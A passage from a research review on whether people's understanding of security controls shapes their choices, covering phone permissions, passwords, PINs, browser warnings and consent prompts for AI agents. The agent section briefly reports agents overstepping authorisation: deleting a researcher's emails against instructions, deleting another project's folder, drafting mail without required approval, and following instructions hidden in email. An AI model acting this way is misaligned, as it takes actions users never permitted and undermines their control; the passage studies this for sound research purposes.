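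The researchers then showed everyone the same requests again with one extra line of information. Of those who had said yes and then learned that the app would use the data in the background, 17% to 46% now said no, depending on the app and phone. A poor app-store rating had at least as much effect, changing the minds of 26% to 62% of those who saw it. A rating contains no information about what a permission covers, so people seem to have based their choices partly on whether they trusted the app.

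### Expecting the request

Cao and colleagues studied real decisions on people's own phones, using an app that ran in the background for 30 days. It recorded each permission participants granted or denied and followed about 30% of these decisions with a short survey. Participants in ten countries and regions made 36,152 decisions and refused 16.7% of requests. *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) found a similar rate, with 157 participants accepting 84% of requests.

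Cao and colleagues asked people whether they had expected each request, but did not test what people thought it covered. People refused 12.2% of the requests they had expected and 26.9% of those they had not. After the researchers accounted for 11 other factors, including country, education and privacy attitudes, the odds of refusal (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of allowing) were about 3.4 times as high for unexpected requests as for expected ones.

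However, people said whether they had expected a request just after deciding on it, and someone who had just refused may have been readier to call it unexpected. Cao and colleagues had also asked people at installation which permissions they thought the app would need, which avoids the problem. Measured this way, the difference was much smaller. People refused 10.2% of the requests they had expected and 14.2% of those they had not. Some of the gap between the two results probably reflects a real change in expectations, because people learn what an app does by using it. In about a quarter of the decisions for which Cao and colleagues had both answers, people had not foreseen the request at installation but expected it by the time it came.

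Other research suggests that people judge requests by what they think the app needs. *User Understanding of Privacy Permissions in Mobile Augmented Reality* (2025) reports a survey in which people said they were willing to allow requests that clearly matched a feature, such as location for a stargazing app. Help Net Security's *Google Play Store's privacy practices still confuse Android users* describes research in which permissions that seemed out of place caused the most unease.

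People can also misjudge what an app needs. Help Net Security reports that people often assume an app will not run unless they grant every permission it requests. Among Cao's participants, the belief that the app would not work otherwise was a reason for 25% of grants. Some may have been right, but those who were wrong gave away data because they misunderstood what refusing would do, even if they understood the permission itself.

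### Seeing a reason

Cao and colleagues found that people refused 7.1% of permission requests when the app gave a reason and 15.4% when it didn't. This comparison, which they present as a halving of refusals, leaves out many of the people who said no.

Some apps explain a permission in their own window, with a button such as "Not now". Anyone who presses it may never see the official request. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals in English-language windows but did not count them in their refusal rate. Only 1,804 explanations led to a recorded decision, and 7.1% of those decisions, about 128, were refusals. Adding the 540 gives 668 refusals out of 2,344, or about 28%. This may be too high, because one person could dismiss the same window several times. Even so, it is unclear whether explanations reduced refusals at all.

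*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that gives better evidence. In it, 473 people each tried four working mock-ups from a set based on 30 real apps. The permission request appeared either as soon as the app opened or when the person reached the feature that needed it, with or without a reason. Participants saw all four combinations in random order, one per app, and then said whether they would allow the request.

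Elbitar and colleagues estimate that people would allow 74% of requests made at the start without a reason and 92% of those made at the relevant moment with one. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of allowing a request by 2.7, and asking at the relevant moment by 1.5.

Before trying each app, participants rated how clear it was why the app would need the permission. Each extra point on the seven-point scale doubled the odds that they would allow it, so a two-point difference went with a larger change than adding a reason did. This links a form of understanding to choice in the same person, but participants were rating their own understanding of the purpose. They could give a high rating without knowing what else the permission allowed.

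It is also unclear how much the content of the reason mattered. When Elbitar and colleagues asked people to recall the reason, only 49% of the answers were right and 45% were unrelated to it. The main results held among people who recalled at least one reason. But the experiment used only plausible reasons, with no empty or misleading ones for comparison.

Outside an experiment, the developer that wants the data writes the explanation in the prompt. Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025), who collected 428 screenshots of such explanations, note that developers are free to design and phrase them. In Shen's survey, 54.7% of iPhone users did not know that the explanation came from the app's developer, and most of these thought it came from the phone's own system. An explanation may therefore persuade people partly because they are wrong about who wrote it, so a higher acceptance rate does not mean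 that people are choosing better.

### How the three compare

Converting the published results to odds makes a rough comparison possible. A figure above 1 means people were more likely to allow the request.

| What people had | Study | Odds of allowing the request, compared with people who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the permission covers | Shen and colleagues | 0.6 to 1.2 times, depending on the app and phone |
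| Expectation of the request when it came | Cao and colleagues | 3.4 times |
| A stated reason | Elbitar and colleagues | 2.7 times |
| A stated reason | Cao and colleagues | 2.1 times, leaving out "Not now" refusals |

The best predictor of people's decisions was whether they expected the request. Whether they saw a reason for it came second, and whether they knew what the permission covered was a much weaker predictor. This ranking is tentative because none of these studies measured all three in the same people. Also, Cao's participants made real decisions, while Shen's and Elbitar's answered questions about apps they were only trying out. The strongest figure also comes from a question people answered after deciding.

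Future studies could compare the three directly by combining a quiz with records of real choices. *Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox* (2026) surveyed 525 Chinese Android users and used an app to record, over two weeks, which permissions they granted to 15 mainstream apps. A similar study could add survey questions about scope and expectation.

People who knew what a permission covered tended to allow slightly less, whereas people who expected the request or saw a reason for it allowed more. For example, learning that the Phone permission reveals the phone's ID gives people a new reason to refuse it, while learning why an app requests their location gives them a new reason to agree. These effects could cancel out in a comprehension score that combined both kinds of knowledge, so the score could show no link with choice even if each kind mattered.

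Whether a permission seems to fit an app's purpose is also a poor guide when the permission allows more than users expect. Shen and colleagues give the example of Facebook's Android app, which, according to reports in March 2018, had uploaded users' call histories and text messages. Users had granted the permissions, and some discovered this only when they downloaded the data Facebook held about them. Access to calls and messages may well have seemed reasonable for an app that people used to keep in touch. Users had grounds to refuse only if they knew what the permission covered or how Facebook would use it.

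In some households, the phone's owner never sees the permission prompts. When somebody else sets up the phone, that person usually answers them, so the owner's understanding cannot affect the choice. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026), a study of people with limited literacy, reports that 28 participants could not recall an app ever asking for permission and 19 did not know why apps ask. One was sure that photos could reach other people only if the participant sent them.

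## Whether higher stakes or better explanations change what people choose

The Signal survey and most of the permission studies compared people who already differed in what they understood. Researchers can get closer to a cause by recording what people choose when the things at stake differ in value, or by randomly giving people different explanations and comparing what they do next.

### Passwords for accounts of different value

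If people choose a password according to what it protects, they should use a better one for a bank than for a games site. Wash and Rader, in *Prioritizing Security over Usability*, looked for this pattern among 134 students at an American university, none of whom studied computer science or engineering. For six weeks in 2015, a browser plug-in recorded each time the students typed a password into a website. It sent the researchers a hash, a scrambled version that let them detect reuse without seeing the password. The log covers 853 passwords and 1,010 websites.

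The plug-in also calculated each password's complexity in bits:

complexity = number of characters × log₂(number of possible characters)

A seven-character password of lowercase letters and digits scores 7 × log₂(36), or about 36 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of possible passwords. The formula ignores how popular a password is, so "monkey12" scores the same as eight random letters and digits. Wash and Rader used it because it resembles what people think makes a password secure. When they showed 300 people pairs of leaked passwords, people picked the more complex one as more secure 46% of the time and the less complex one 31% of the time. Complexity therefore roughly indicates how secure the students meant a password to be, but it is a poor measure of actual security.

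Wash and Rader tested four explanations of how people choose passwords. The first was that people reuse one good password wherever a site accepts it. Only two of the 134 students had a single password for everything, and 54 used their most common password on fewer than half of their sites. Students reused passwords, but they had several and needed some way to decide which to use where.

The sites' rules don't seem to have determined how complex most passwords were, since the passwords averaged 21 bits more than the rules required and only 16.2% were at or below the minimum. Stricter sites did have slightly more complex passwords (r = 0.18), but enforcement alone could explain that link. When Wash and Rader drew leaked passwords at random and threw out any that broke a site's rules, the correlation was 0.23.

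The data didn't support the third explanation, that people save typing by choosing simple passwords for the sites where they log in most. The correlation between password complexity and logins per day was 0.00. Wash and Rader point out that people usually choose a password before they know how often a site will ask for it.

Only the fourth explanation held up, that people consider how much security an account needs. Passwords averaged 57.2 bits on the university's sites and 55.1 on financial sites, compared with 46.9 on game sites and 43.9 on travel sites. The gap between university and travel sites is equivalent to two or three extra characters.

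These differences are real but small. The type of site accounted for 7% of the variation in complexity. Wash and Rader asked 231 other students at the university how important 213 of the sites were to them, and those ratings accounted for less than 1% of the variation (r = 0.09). These students had not chosen the passwords and answered two years later, so their ratings probably understate the link. But ratings of the personal information that people enter on a site, which is much of what a password protects, had almost no relationship with complexity (r = 0.02). Social networks hold a lot of personal information, and their passwords averaged 50.0 bits, about the same as passwords overall.

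Wash and Rader relied most on the university password, which students typed often and which opened many systems. Students trying to save effort would have kept it simple, but it was the most complex password of all, as expected if they were thinking of security. However, the university also set a strict minimum of 47 bits. Students exceeded it by 10 bits, less than half the average excess across sites, so the rule may explain much of the result.

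The value of an account therefore seems to have influenced these students a little. The log did not record what each student believed a password protected. Wash and Rader also pooled everyone's passwords, so their averages do not show whether individual students chose better passwords for their more valuable accounts.

### Five ways to ask for a longer PIN

Researchers can test the effect of an explanation more strictly by varying it themselves. In *The Same PIN, Just Longer*, Munyendo, Markert and colleagues (2022) asked 1,010 people to choose a four-digit PIN for their smartphone and then replace it with a six-digit one. They randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. Four groups read different reasons for the change. The fifth read a neutral request but could not choose a PIN that contained all four old digits in their original order.

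Munyendo and colleagues then simulated two attackers. One tried common six-digit PINs, and the other knew the victim's old PIN and tried likely extensions of it, such as 123412 for 1234. The table shows the share of PINs each attacker would guess within 30 tries.

| Group | What participants read | Guessed from common PINs | Guessed by someone who knew the old PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (201 people) | To continue the study, they must select a six-digit PIN | 10.4% | 25.4% |
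| New phone (201) | They should imagine upgrading to a phone that requires a longer PIN | 9.0% | 30.3% |
| Insecure PIN (200) | Research has shown that their four-digit PIN is insecure and easy to guess | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| Leaked PIN (203) | They should imagine that someone has learned their four-digit PIN | 4.4% | 24.6% |
| Old PIN blocked (205) | The neutral request | More than 10.4% | 16.6% |

People who had read about a threat did about twice as well against an attacker trying common PINs as those who had read the neutral request. Munyendo and colleagues did not test the messages against one another. A standard test on their percentages gives p-values of about 0.02 for each threat message compared with the neutral one, but correcting for multiple comparisons could raise these above 0.05. The neutral group had also chosen slightly weaker four-digit PINs before reading any message. The threat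 messages probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

Reading about an attacker who knew their old PIN barely changed how often people based the new one on it. In the one group that had just read about this danger, 93 of 203 people (46%) did so, compared with 47% in the neutral group. This is odd, because anyone who understood that a stranger knew their PIN had an obvious reason to choose an unrelated one. People in the warned group seem to have tried harder without working out what the threat meant for their choice.

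People's answers about their old PINs support this reading. In the group that imagined a leak, 61% still called the old PIN secure or somewhat secure, and few of their explanations mentioned that somebody had learned it. Because the leak was only imaginary, some may have rated the PIN as if it hadn't happened. Among those who had read that their PIN was insecure, 41% called it secure and 41% insecure. The two groups held quite different beliefs about the old PIN, but the new PINs they chose were equally hard to guess. Any mention of a threat may be enough to make people take more care.

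In all five groups, more than three quarters of participants thought that their six-digit PIN was more secure than their four-digit one. Against someone with only a few guesses, they were largely wrong. Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, collected PINs from 1,220 people and found no significant difference between the two lengths:

| Number of guesses | Four-digit PINs guessed | Six-digit PINs guessed |
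|---|---|---|
| 10 (the most an iPhone allows) | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 13.3% |

Markert and colleagues suggest that people know many memorable four-digit numbers, including dates, but fewer six-digit ones. They also suggest that people may feel safer with six digits and so choose less carefully.

### Blocking weak PINs

A phone can also refuse an obvious PIN, whatever its owner believes. Markert and colleagues tested several blocklists, or lists of PINs that trigger a warning when chosen. To get Apple's lists, they built a device that typed every possible PIN into an iPhone and photographed the screen, and they found 274 PINs on the four-digit list. Apple lets people keep a blocked PIN after warning them that it "can be easily guessed". Of the 28 participants who saw this warning about a four-digit PIN, 19 kept the PIN, and one explained that it was the number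 they could remember.

Apple's list of blocked PINs did not significantly improve the PINs people chose, even when Markert and colleagues enforced it so that people could not bypass the warning. Enforcing a list ten times as long, with 2,740 PINs, did improve them. An attacker who knew the longer list guessed only 1% of PINs in 100 tries, compared with 17% when people chose freely.

The long list worked because of the PINs on it, and probably not because people were warned that their first choice was easy to guess. Markert and colleagues included a group in which the survey rejected everyone's first PIN with the same warning, then accepted any different PIN. The attacker guessed 16% of this group's PINs, so being warned and having to choose again made almost no difference.

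Having their first choice rejected led people to rate their final PIN as more secure than people who had chosen freely rated theirs, although it was about as easy to guess. For six-digit PINs, rejecting the first choice may have helped a little. The attacker guessed 5% of those PINs in 30 tries, compared with 9% of freely chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This resembles the effect of the threat messages in Munyendo's experiment.

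The long list was also a nuisance. It blocked the first choice of 88 of the 127 people who faced it, and on average they needed about three attempts and 25 seconds to set a PIN, compared with eight seconds for people who chose freely. They also found their PINs harder to remember. Markert and colleagues estimate from the PINs people tried that blocking about a tenth of all four-digit PINs would be the best compromise.

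### A browser warning that people obeyed without understanding

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, it checks a certificate that identifies the site's server. If the check fails, somebody on the network may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owners may have made a setup mistake. The browser then shows a warning, often called an SSL warning after an older name for this kind of encryption, and lets the user decide whether to continue.

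In 2013 and 2014, users of Google's Chrome browser continued past about two thirds of SSL warnings. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, redesigned the warning for a version of Chrome released in August 2014. They wanted people to understand the danger or, if that failed, at least to turn back. They replaced a heading about the site's untrusted certificate with "Your connection is not private", followed by a single sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. A standard readability formula put the old text at an eleventh-grade level and the new text between the sixth and seventh grades.

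Felt and colleagues also changed the layout. They made the button for leaving the site bright blue, and anyone who wanted to continue had to click "Advanced" to find a plain text link. They call this "opinionated design" because it uses the layout to recommend one option.

To measure comprehension, the researchers collected 7,537 answers from people who had to answer one survey question before reading a website. Each person saw a warning text in a neutral layout. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let malware onto the computer or let a hacker read the email. The correct answer, that a hacker might read the email, was chosen by 37.7% of people who saw the old Chrome text and 49.2% of those who saw the new one. Since guessing would give 50%, the new text seems to have misled fewer people without teaching many of them the answer.

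Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored a warning on Bank of America's website. With either text, 18% correctly chose bank statements, while more than 60% thought everything listed was at risk, including documents on their own computer. In a third test, people rated an attack as more likely to succeed when someone was paying bills than when they were watching films. That was sensible, because banks rarely misconfigure their sites, but people judged this equally well with the old text.

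Felt and colleagues randomly assigned users of Chrome's test versions to different warnings for a month and recorded how often they turned back.

| Text | Layout | Warnings shown | Users turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised the rate by 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance. With this many warnings, the text is unlikely to have added more than about three points, although it also slightly enlarged the button for continuing, which may have hidden some of its effect. The new layout added 26 points. When Google gave the grey version to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. So people probably didn't turn back only because the warning looked unfamiliar, especially since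 most users saw at most one a month and had little chance to get used to it.

People who understand a security control may well choose better, as Signal users who could explain the PIN did. But good design can also get people to make the safer choice without understanding it, so a high rate of safe choices doesn't prove that people understood what they were choosing.

The Chrome experiment still leaves open whether understanding affects behaviour. The new text barely improved comprehension, so better comprehension could hardly have changed behaviour much. Felt and colleagues also measured comprehension and behaviour in different people, so they cannot tell whether the users who understood the warning were the ones who turned back. They call for research that measures both in the same population.

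Turning back is also not always the right decision. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks and which from badly configured sites. A user who gave up on a harmless site lost access to it for no benefit, but the experiment counted this as a success. They still rank getting users to understand warnings above getting them to obey, and say they were disappointed with their result.

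### Designing a warning around what people believe

The alternative is to find out what people think a warning means and write it with those beliefs in mind. Felt and colleagues cite interviews by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people thought certificate warnings concerned antivirus software or security updates. Six non-experts thought they could safely ignore such a warning on a bank's website because banks have good security. Simpler text would not correct that belief. It would be more useful to explain that the page might not have come from the bank.

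Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2011), in *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, tested warnings they had redesigned with such beliefs in mind. Their online study of 733 people compared four existing warnings with two new versions of each, in low-risk and high-risk situations. Unlike the Chrome researchers, they measured understanding, motivation and response in the same study.

In some cases, the new versions significantly improved both people's understanding and their motivation to take the safest action. Motivation seemed to predict the safest action better than understanding did. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues caution that other factors may have contributed. Their result fits Munyendo's experiment, where people who read about a threat chose less common PINs but did not apply what they had read to the old PIN.

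Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also could not show that people responded differently to low and high risk. This matters more for the case for mental models than the size of any improvement, because someone who understands a warning should heed it more often when the danger is greater. A redesign that makes people equally cautious whatever the risk works much like Chrome's blue button. A fair test of an informative warning would check whether people stop at dangerous requests and continue past harmless ones. The Chrome experiment could not be used to check this, because it had no record of which warnings were harmless.

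Designers can combine the two approaches. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a new Firefox warning with plainer text and a section on what the user can do. Mozilla wanted people to understand the situation and to avoid unsafe sites, especially if they did not fully understand, and it reports that it met these goals. It also wanted to stop people from switching to another browser when they saw a warning, a risk that Felt and colleagues accepted when they hid the link for continuing.

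### When people have to judge for themselves

Defenders of explanation can reply that good design protects people only in the situations its designers foresaw. Chrome's users may have learned to press the blue button. If so, that habit will lead them to grant access when another program makes "Allow" the blue button. Someone who knows what an attacker on the network can do can use that knowledge to decide.

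Wash and Rader's password study borrows a related distinction from game theory. A choice is what someone does on one occasion, and a strategy is the plan behind it, which also covers situations that haven't come up yet. Two people with different strategies can make the same choices for years and then act quite differently when the rules change. Figures such as Chrome's 62% measure only people's choices, not the strategies behind them.

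In Munyendo's experiment, a rule against reusing the old PIN made things harder for an attacker who knew that PIN. But nobody had explained to the people under this rule what makes a PIN weak, and those who could not extend their old PIN often chose something obvious. Eight of the 205 people in this group chose 123456, compared with four of the 201 in the neutral group, and the group's PINs were the easiest of any group's to guess from a list of common ones.

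Explanations don't automatically carry over to later choices either. Nearly half of the people who imagined that a PIN had leaked still reused it a moment later. A rule of thumb, such as never basing a new PIN on one that somebody else knows, might have helped them more. Wash and Rader have argued for this kind of help, which shapes how people think about security without trying to make them experts. These experiments don't show whether it would prepare people for an unfamiliar decision better than a well-designed screen would, because neither Munyendo's team nor the Chrome researchers observed participants making one.

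How much this matters depends on whether the designer can know the right answer in advance. A phone can reject the PIN 123456, and a browser can make leaving a site with a failed certificate the easy option. But when an app requests permission to read someone's calendar, the right answer depends on what that person wants, so a designer who highlights one button is guessing for them.

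## What AI agents ask people to consent to

Most consent prompts from AI agents are like the calendar request, because the right answer depends on what the user wants. Suppose the user who wanted an assistant to find a hotel booking in their mail also wants it to ask the hotel for a later check-out. They have to consent twice, first when they link the mail account and again when the assistant is ready to send the message.

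### Linking the account and approving the message

To link the account, the user picks Gmail from the assistant's list of services, which opens a Google page listing the permissions the assistant is requesting. If the user agrees, Google issues a token that lets the assistant access the account without the user's password. According to Google, an app with permission to manage account data can edit, create and delete that data. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, a help page for the assistant Claude, says that Google's page mentions permission to send email. Someone who only wants to find a booking therefore sees a request that also covers sending email.

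The second moment comes when the message to the hotel is ready and the assistant shows an approval prompt. The user can read the message before allowing it. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter had to click "Details" to see the exact email before clicking "Allow". The email arrived seconds later.

Linking the account determines the most the assistant can do in the mailbox, and the approval settings determine when it has to ask first. People could easily assume that stricter approval settings reduce the assistant's access. OpenAI warns in *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* that changing a permission setting does not revoke access to the account. To revoke access, the user has to disconnect the account.

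Many agents reach mail, files and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools that other programs provide. Its specification requires the application running the agent to get the user's consent before calling any tool. But the protocol cannot enforce this and leaves the design of the prompts to each application, as Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Options, Not Clicks*.

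### What people knew about access they had granted

People were linking accounts long before AI agents existed. *Cognitive Disconnect* (Robinson and Bonneau, 2014) studied Facebook Connect, which let people log in to other websites with their Facebook account and let those websites ask to read data from their profile or post on it. Facebook had eight posting permissions, including ones for photos, status updates and check-ins, and a site that requested any one of them received all eight. Users saw only that the site would like to "post to Facebook for you". Facebook told the researchers that it grouped permissions to make them easier to understand.

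Robinson and Bonneau recruited 600 people online. They showed each person who had already seen a Facebook login either a request to read data or a request to post. Participants then picked from a list what they thought the site would be able to do. On average, they recognised 80% of the reading permissions but only 26% of the posting permissions, and 9% realised that the site could add or change photos.

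The reading request was easier partly because it named most of the data. One version mentioned the News Feed, and 82% of people knew the site could see it. Only 63% knew that the same permission also covered the user's wall, which the request did not mention. The high score may therefore reflect people matching words on the screen more than understanding the system. In a separate survey of 100 people, most did not realise that a site with permission to see their photos could also see albums they had marked as private.

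People seem to have guessed what the vague posting request allowed from what they knew about the site. The access was the same in every case. When the request came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, 22% realised that the site could add or change photos. When it came from the travel site TripAdvisor, 25% realised that the site could publish check-ins, compared with 13% for a site with an invented name. Such guesses will probably work less well for a general-purpose assistant, which might use a mailbox for almost anything.

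Robinson and Bonneau measured comprehension right after people read a request. Balash and colleagues (2022), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, instead asked people about access they had already granted. Of 432 people, 203 said they had never given another company's app access to their Google account or were unsure. Ninety-five of those 203 took a second survey, and installed a browser extension for it that read their account settings. The settings showed that 52 of the 95 had granted such access.

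The second survey showed participants up to three apps linked to their own accounts. Of the 143 people who had linked apps, 70 (49%) had not known that at least one of the apps could access their account data. Some had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised that it could still get into their Google account. On average, the apps had had access for 285 days.

Balash and colleagues also asked how well people understood each permission, and 31% were not confident that they understood at least one. People rated their own understanding, so the other 69% may not have understood their permissions either. Sixty-one per cent considered at least one of their permissions unnecessary, yet more than half did not want to change what their apps could access. Balash and colleagues did not test whether people who understood their permissions were more likely to want to change them.

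A few participants trusted an app because the request came through Google, a mistaken belief that could have directly affected their choice. One wrote that it was "okay since Google was allowing it". Google tells users that these apps belong to other companies and to grant access only if they trust the company. People linking an assistant to Gmail see the same kind of Google page, so they could make the same mistake.

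People can understand requests much better when a study draws attention to them. *OAuthHub* (2026), which proposes a way to give apps narrower access, reports that 91% to 97% of participants understood that ordinary requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability would give full access to their data. Participants understood the narrower requests about as well and were more willing to approve them, so their greater willingness probably came from the narrower access, not from better understanding. Too few participants misunderstood the requests for the study to show whether people who misunderstand choose differently. The study also measured how likely people said they were to grant access, not what they did.

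### Five commercial agents and 21 proposals

Many agent products now let users limit what an agent can access and also ask them to approve individual actions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users configure the scope of access, and 15 asked for approval while the agent was working.

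Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They gave two chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the test and asked them to draft and send an email. They gave two desktop agents access to a folder of files. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controlled a browser on a remote computer.

| Agent | When it asked for approval | What users could change afterwards |
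|---|---|---|
| Claude (mail account) | Before actions set to "Needs approval", although it sometimes created a draft without asking | Users could block a tool or revoke access to it |
| ChatGPT chat (mail account) | Before every action that a permission covered | Users could not turn the prompts off or approve actions in advance |
| Claude Cowork (files) | When it needed a new permission, such as deleting files in a folder | Users could not withdraw a folder permission within the app |
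| Codex (files) | Before actions, unless the user had turned on automatic review by a language model | Users could turn automatic review on or off at any time, but only for all tools at once |
| ChatGPT agent mode (remote browser) | Never, even before opening Gmail | There were no permissions to change |

Claude Cowork's prompt misleadingly indicated that the permission would end when the user started a new task. New tasks did start without the permission, but the old task stayed in the app's history and regained its access if the user reopened it. Users who read the prompt carefully and remembered it would have been wrong about when the access ended, but a comprehension quiz that used the prompt's wording as its answer key would have marked them correct.

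Michael and Roesner reproduced Claude's unapproved drafts at least three times in June and July and reported the problem to Anthropic on 2 July. They cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found a similar gap between what users authorise on screen and what takes effect in the system.

The 21 systems proposed by researchers mostly try to avoid prompting users constantly. In six of them, users write rules in ordinary language, such as what the agent may send and to whom. Five others take no rules and predict what to permit from the user's request and other context, so a user's understanding of permissions can affect the outcome only through how they word the request. Only three of the 21 rely on the user to judge actions as they come up, whereas four of the five commercial agents did so at least some of the time. Only six of the proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke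 a permission later.

Both companies' help pages now describe more ways to avoid prompts. For ChatGPT, OpenAI lists four settings: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions", although not every user or app has all of them. The low-risk setting applies unless another setting overrides it, so users who never open the menu may have unknowingly let some actions through. OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email or deleting a file may need more review, but users have to guess how it would classify many others. They may also have to check which mailbox an action concerns, because people have been able to link several Google accounts to ChatGPT at once since 28 August 2026, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports.

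By default, Claude asks before each action it takes in a linked Google account. In Auto mode, it can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* describes sending as a new feature, so the belief that Claude cannot send mail from Gmail, which used to be correct, is now out of date.

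### Where understanding matters more, and where it matters less

A Signal PIN has a few fixed functions, and a phone app's developer largely decides in advance how the app will use a permission. An AI agent's permissions differ in several ways, some of which make a correct mental model more important and others less important.

When people link an account, they do not know what the agent will later do with it. Chen (2026) explains in *Authorization use cases*, a draft for the body that maintains internet standards, that OAuth mainly assumes a user who is present and approves a fixed list of scopes in advance. An agent told to "plan my business trip" splits the task into many actions, and Chen notes that the permissions it needs may become clear only as it works. A correct mental model should therefore matter more when people link an account or set a standing rule, which covers a whole class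 of later actions, because they may never see a prompt for the action that causes trouble.

Some prompts during a task are almost as open-ended as linking an account. When Claude works in a shared channel and first needs a user's linked accounts, that user sees a private prompt. Anthropic explains that clicking "Allow" lets Claude use the accounts as the task requires, and that Claude then checks with the user before posting anything that looks sensitive. But when a prompt shows one complete email and its recipient, the user can judge the message by reading it. The user needs to know very little about scopes, so a correct mental model should matter less here than for a phone permission.

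The agent also chooses its own actions, and it may misread a request or follow instructions that somebody has hidden in an email. This makes it more important for users to know which of their limits the agent cannot override. An agent can disregard an instruction typed in the chat, and Li and colleagues cite a case in which one deleted a researcher's emails after being explicitly told not to. Even an expert cannot predict everything an agent will do, so the most useful thing for users to know is probably the worst that its access would allow.

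A tool's scope can also be much wider than the task. Li and colleagues give an example from GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in repositories, some of them private. A user might let an agent use its GitHub tool to review one issue, which is a public bug report or request. That approval may also give the agent access to every repository the tool can reach. A user who knows this has a good reason to refuse or look for a narrower option, so a correct mental model should matter more. The Android Phone permission was similarly broad, since it also revealed the phone's ID.

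Li and colleagues analysed 50 work sessions by six software developers, in which agents called tools 1,435 times. They classified 291 of these calls (20%) as going beyond what the developer had already authorised, though the count depends on how researchers define the limits of an approval. In one session, an agent working in one project's folder later deleted another project's folder. "Always Allow" would have let through all 291 calls without a new prompt, because it approves a tool whatever the agent does with it.

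Offering narrower permissions can reduce how much the user needs to know. Li and colleagues built a system called ConLeash that offers narrower standing permissions, such as letting the agent search only one folder. In their study, 16 participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only standing option covered the whole tool. They also reported more confidence about what they had permitted, but this measure did not test their comprehension.

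Understanding each prompt is less useful when harm builds up over several steps, because the user then needs to keep track of the whole task. For example, reading a private file and sending an email can each be harmless alone but harmful when the agent does one after the other.

Finally, agents prompt people repeatedly. This should make a correct mental model matter less at each prompt, because people who have stopped reading cannot apply what they know. Thirteen of Li's 16 participants said that they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. A correct model matters more for the decision to choose "Always Allow", which may be the last one the user makes about that tool. Repetition might also teach people what an agent tends to do, if they read its first few prompts. In Cao's study of phone permissions, people came to expect some requests that they had not foreseen at installation.

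### What newcomers thought their agents were doing

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who had never used an AI agent try Manus or Operator, an OpenAI agent since made part of ChatGPT. Each person spent up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks, chosen from planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud as they worked and generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple.

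Some participants misunderstood what the agents could do. One thought they would have to supply the material for their slides and was pleased when the agent did the research itself. Others believed they had to give instructions one step at a time, but the agent treated the first step as the whole task. Participants also expected Operator to make slides itself, but it was trying to use Google Slides and needed them to sign in.

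This last mistake affected how participants read a request for access. Operator prompted them to press "Take Over", sign in to Google and return control. Some thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". Someone who refused for that reason would not have been deciding about account access. Another participant understood that the request was for access and did not want to give the agent their Google account information.

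Participants also had trouble supervising the agents. Manus displayed a running log of its actions, but one person could not tell whether entries such as "clicking element" were jargon or a sign that something had gone wrong. Fourteen of the 31 participants had at least one operational error. When Operator froze without an error message, many did not realise it had failed, and some blamed their computer's security settings.

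Shome and colleagues studied usability in general. They did not test whether participants understood particular permissions, or whether those who did made different choices from those who did not. Some of the mistakes would probably disappear with practice, since a person who presses "Take Over" once will see what it does. People who misjudge how much of their mailbox an agent can reach are less likely to discover the mistake, because the agent may never use the extra access, or may use it without asking.

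## Two hundred people deciding what data an agent may share

Wu, Yang and colleagues collected thousands of permission decisions for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a paper accepted at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They wanted to know what data people would let an agent share, and whether software could learn to decide for them. An agent may need several pieces of data for one task, and asking about each would lead to the approval fatigue that *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also mentions.

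### Training an imaginary assistant

The researchers recruited 205 people in the US through Prolific and removed two for invalid answers. On a website, they asked participants to imagine living in 2049 and training a personal assistant called MIRA. The website presented vignettes, which are short invented situations. In one, the user asks MIRA to plan a weekend in San Francisco that includes surfing. MIRA lists the data it requests, and the participant decides separately on each item, for example whether a weather tool may have the trip dates or a local search tool may have the content of the user's email. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) later reused the participants' answers and reproduced some of the vignettes' wording.

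Participants answered yes or no for each item. They also chose whether MIRA should treat the answer as a standing rule ("always share" or "never share") or ask them again next time.

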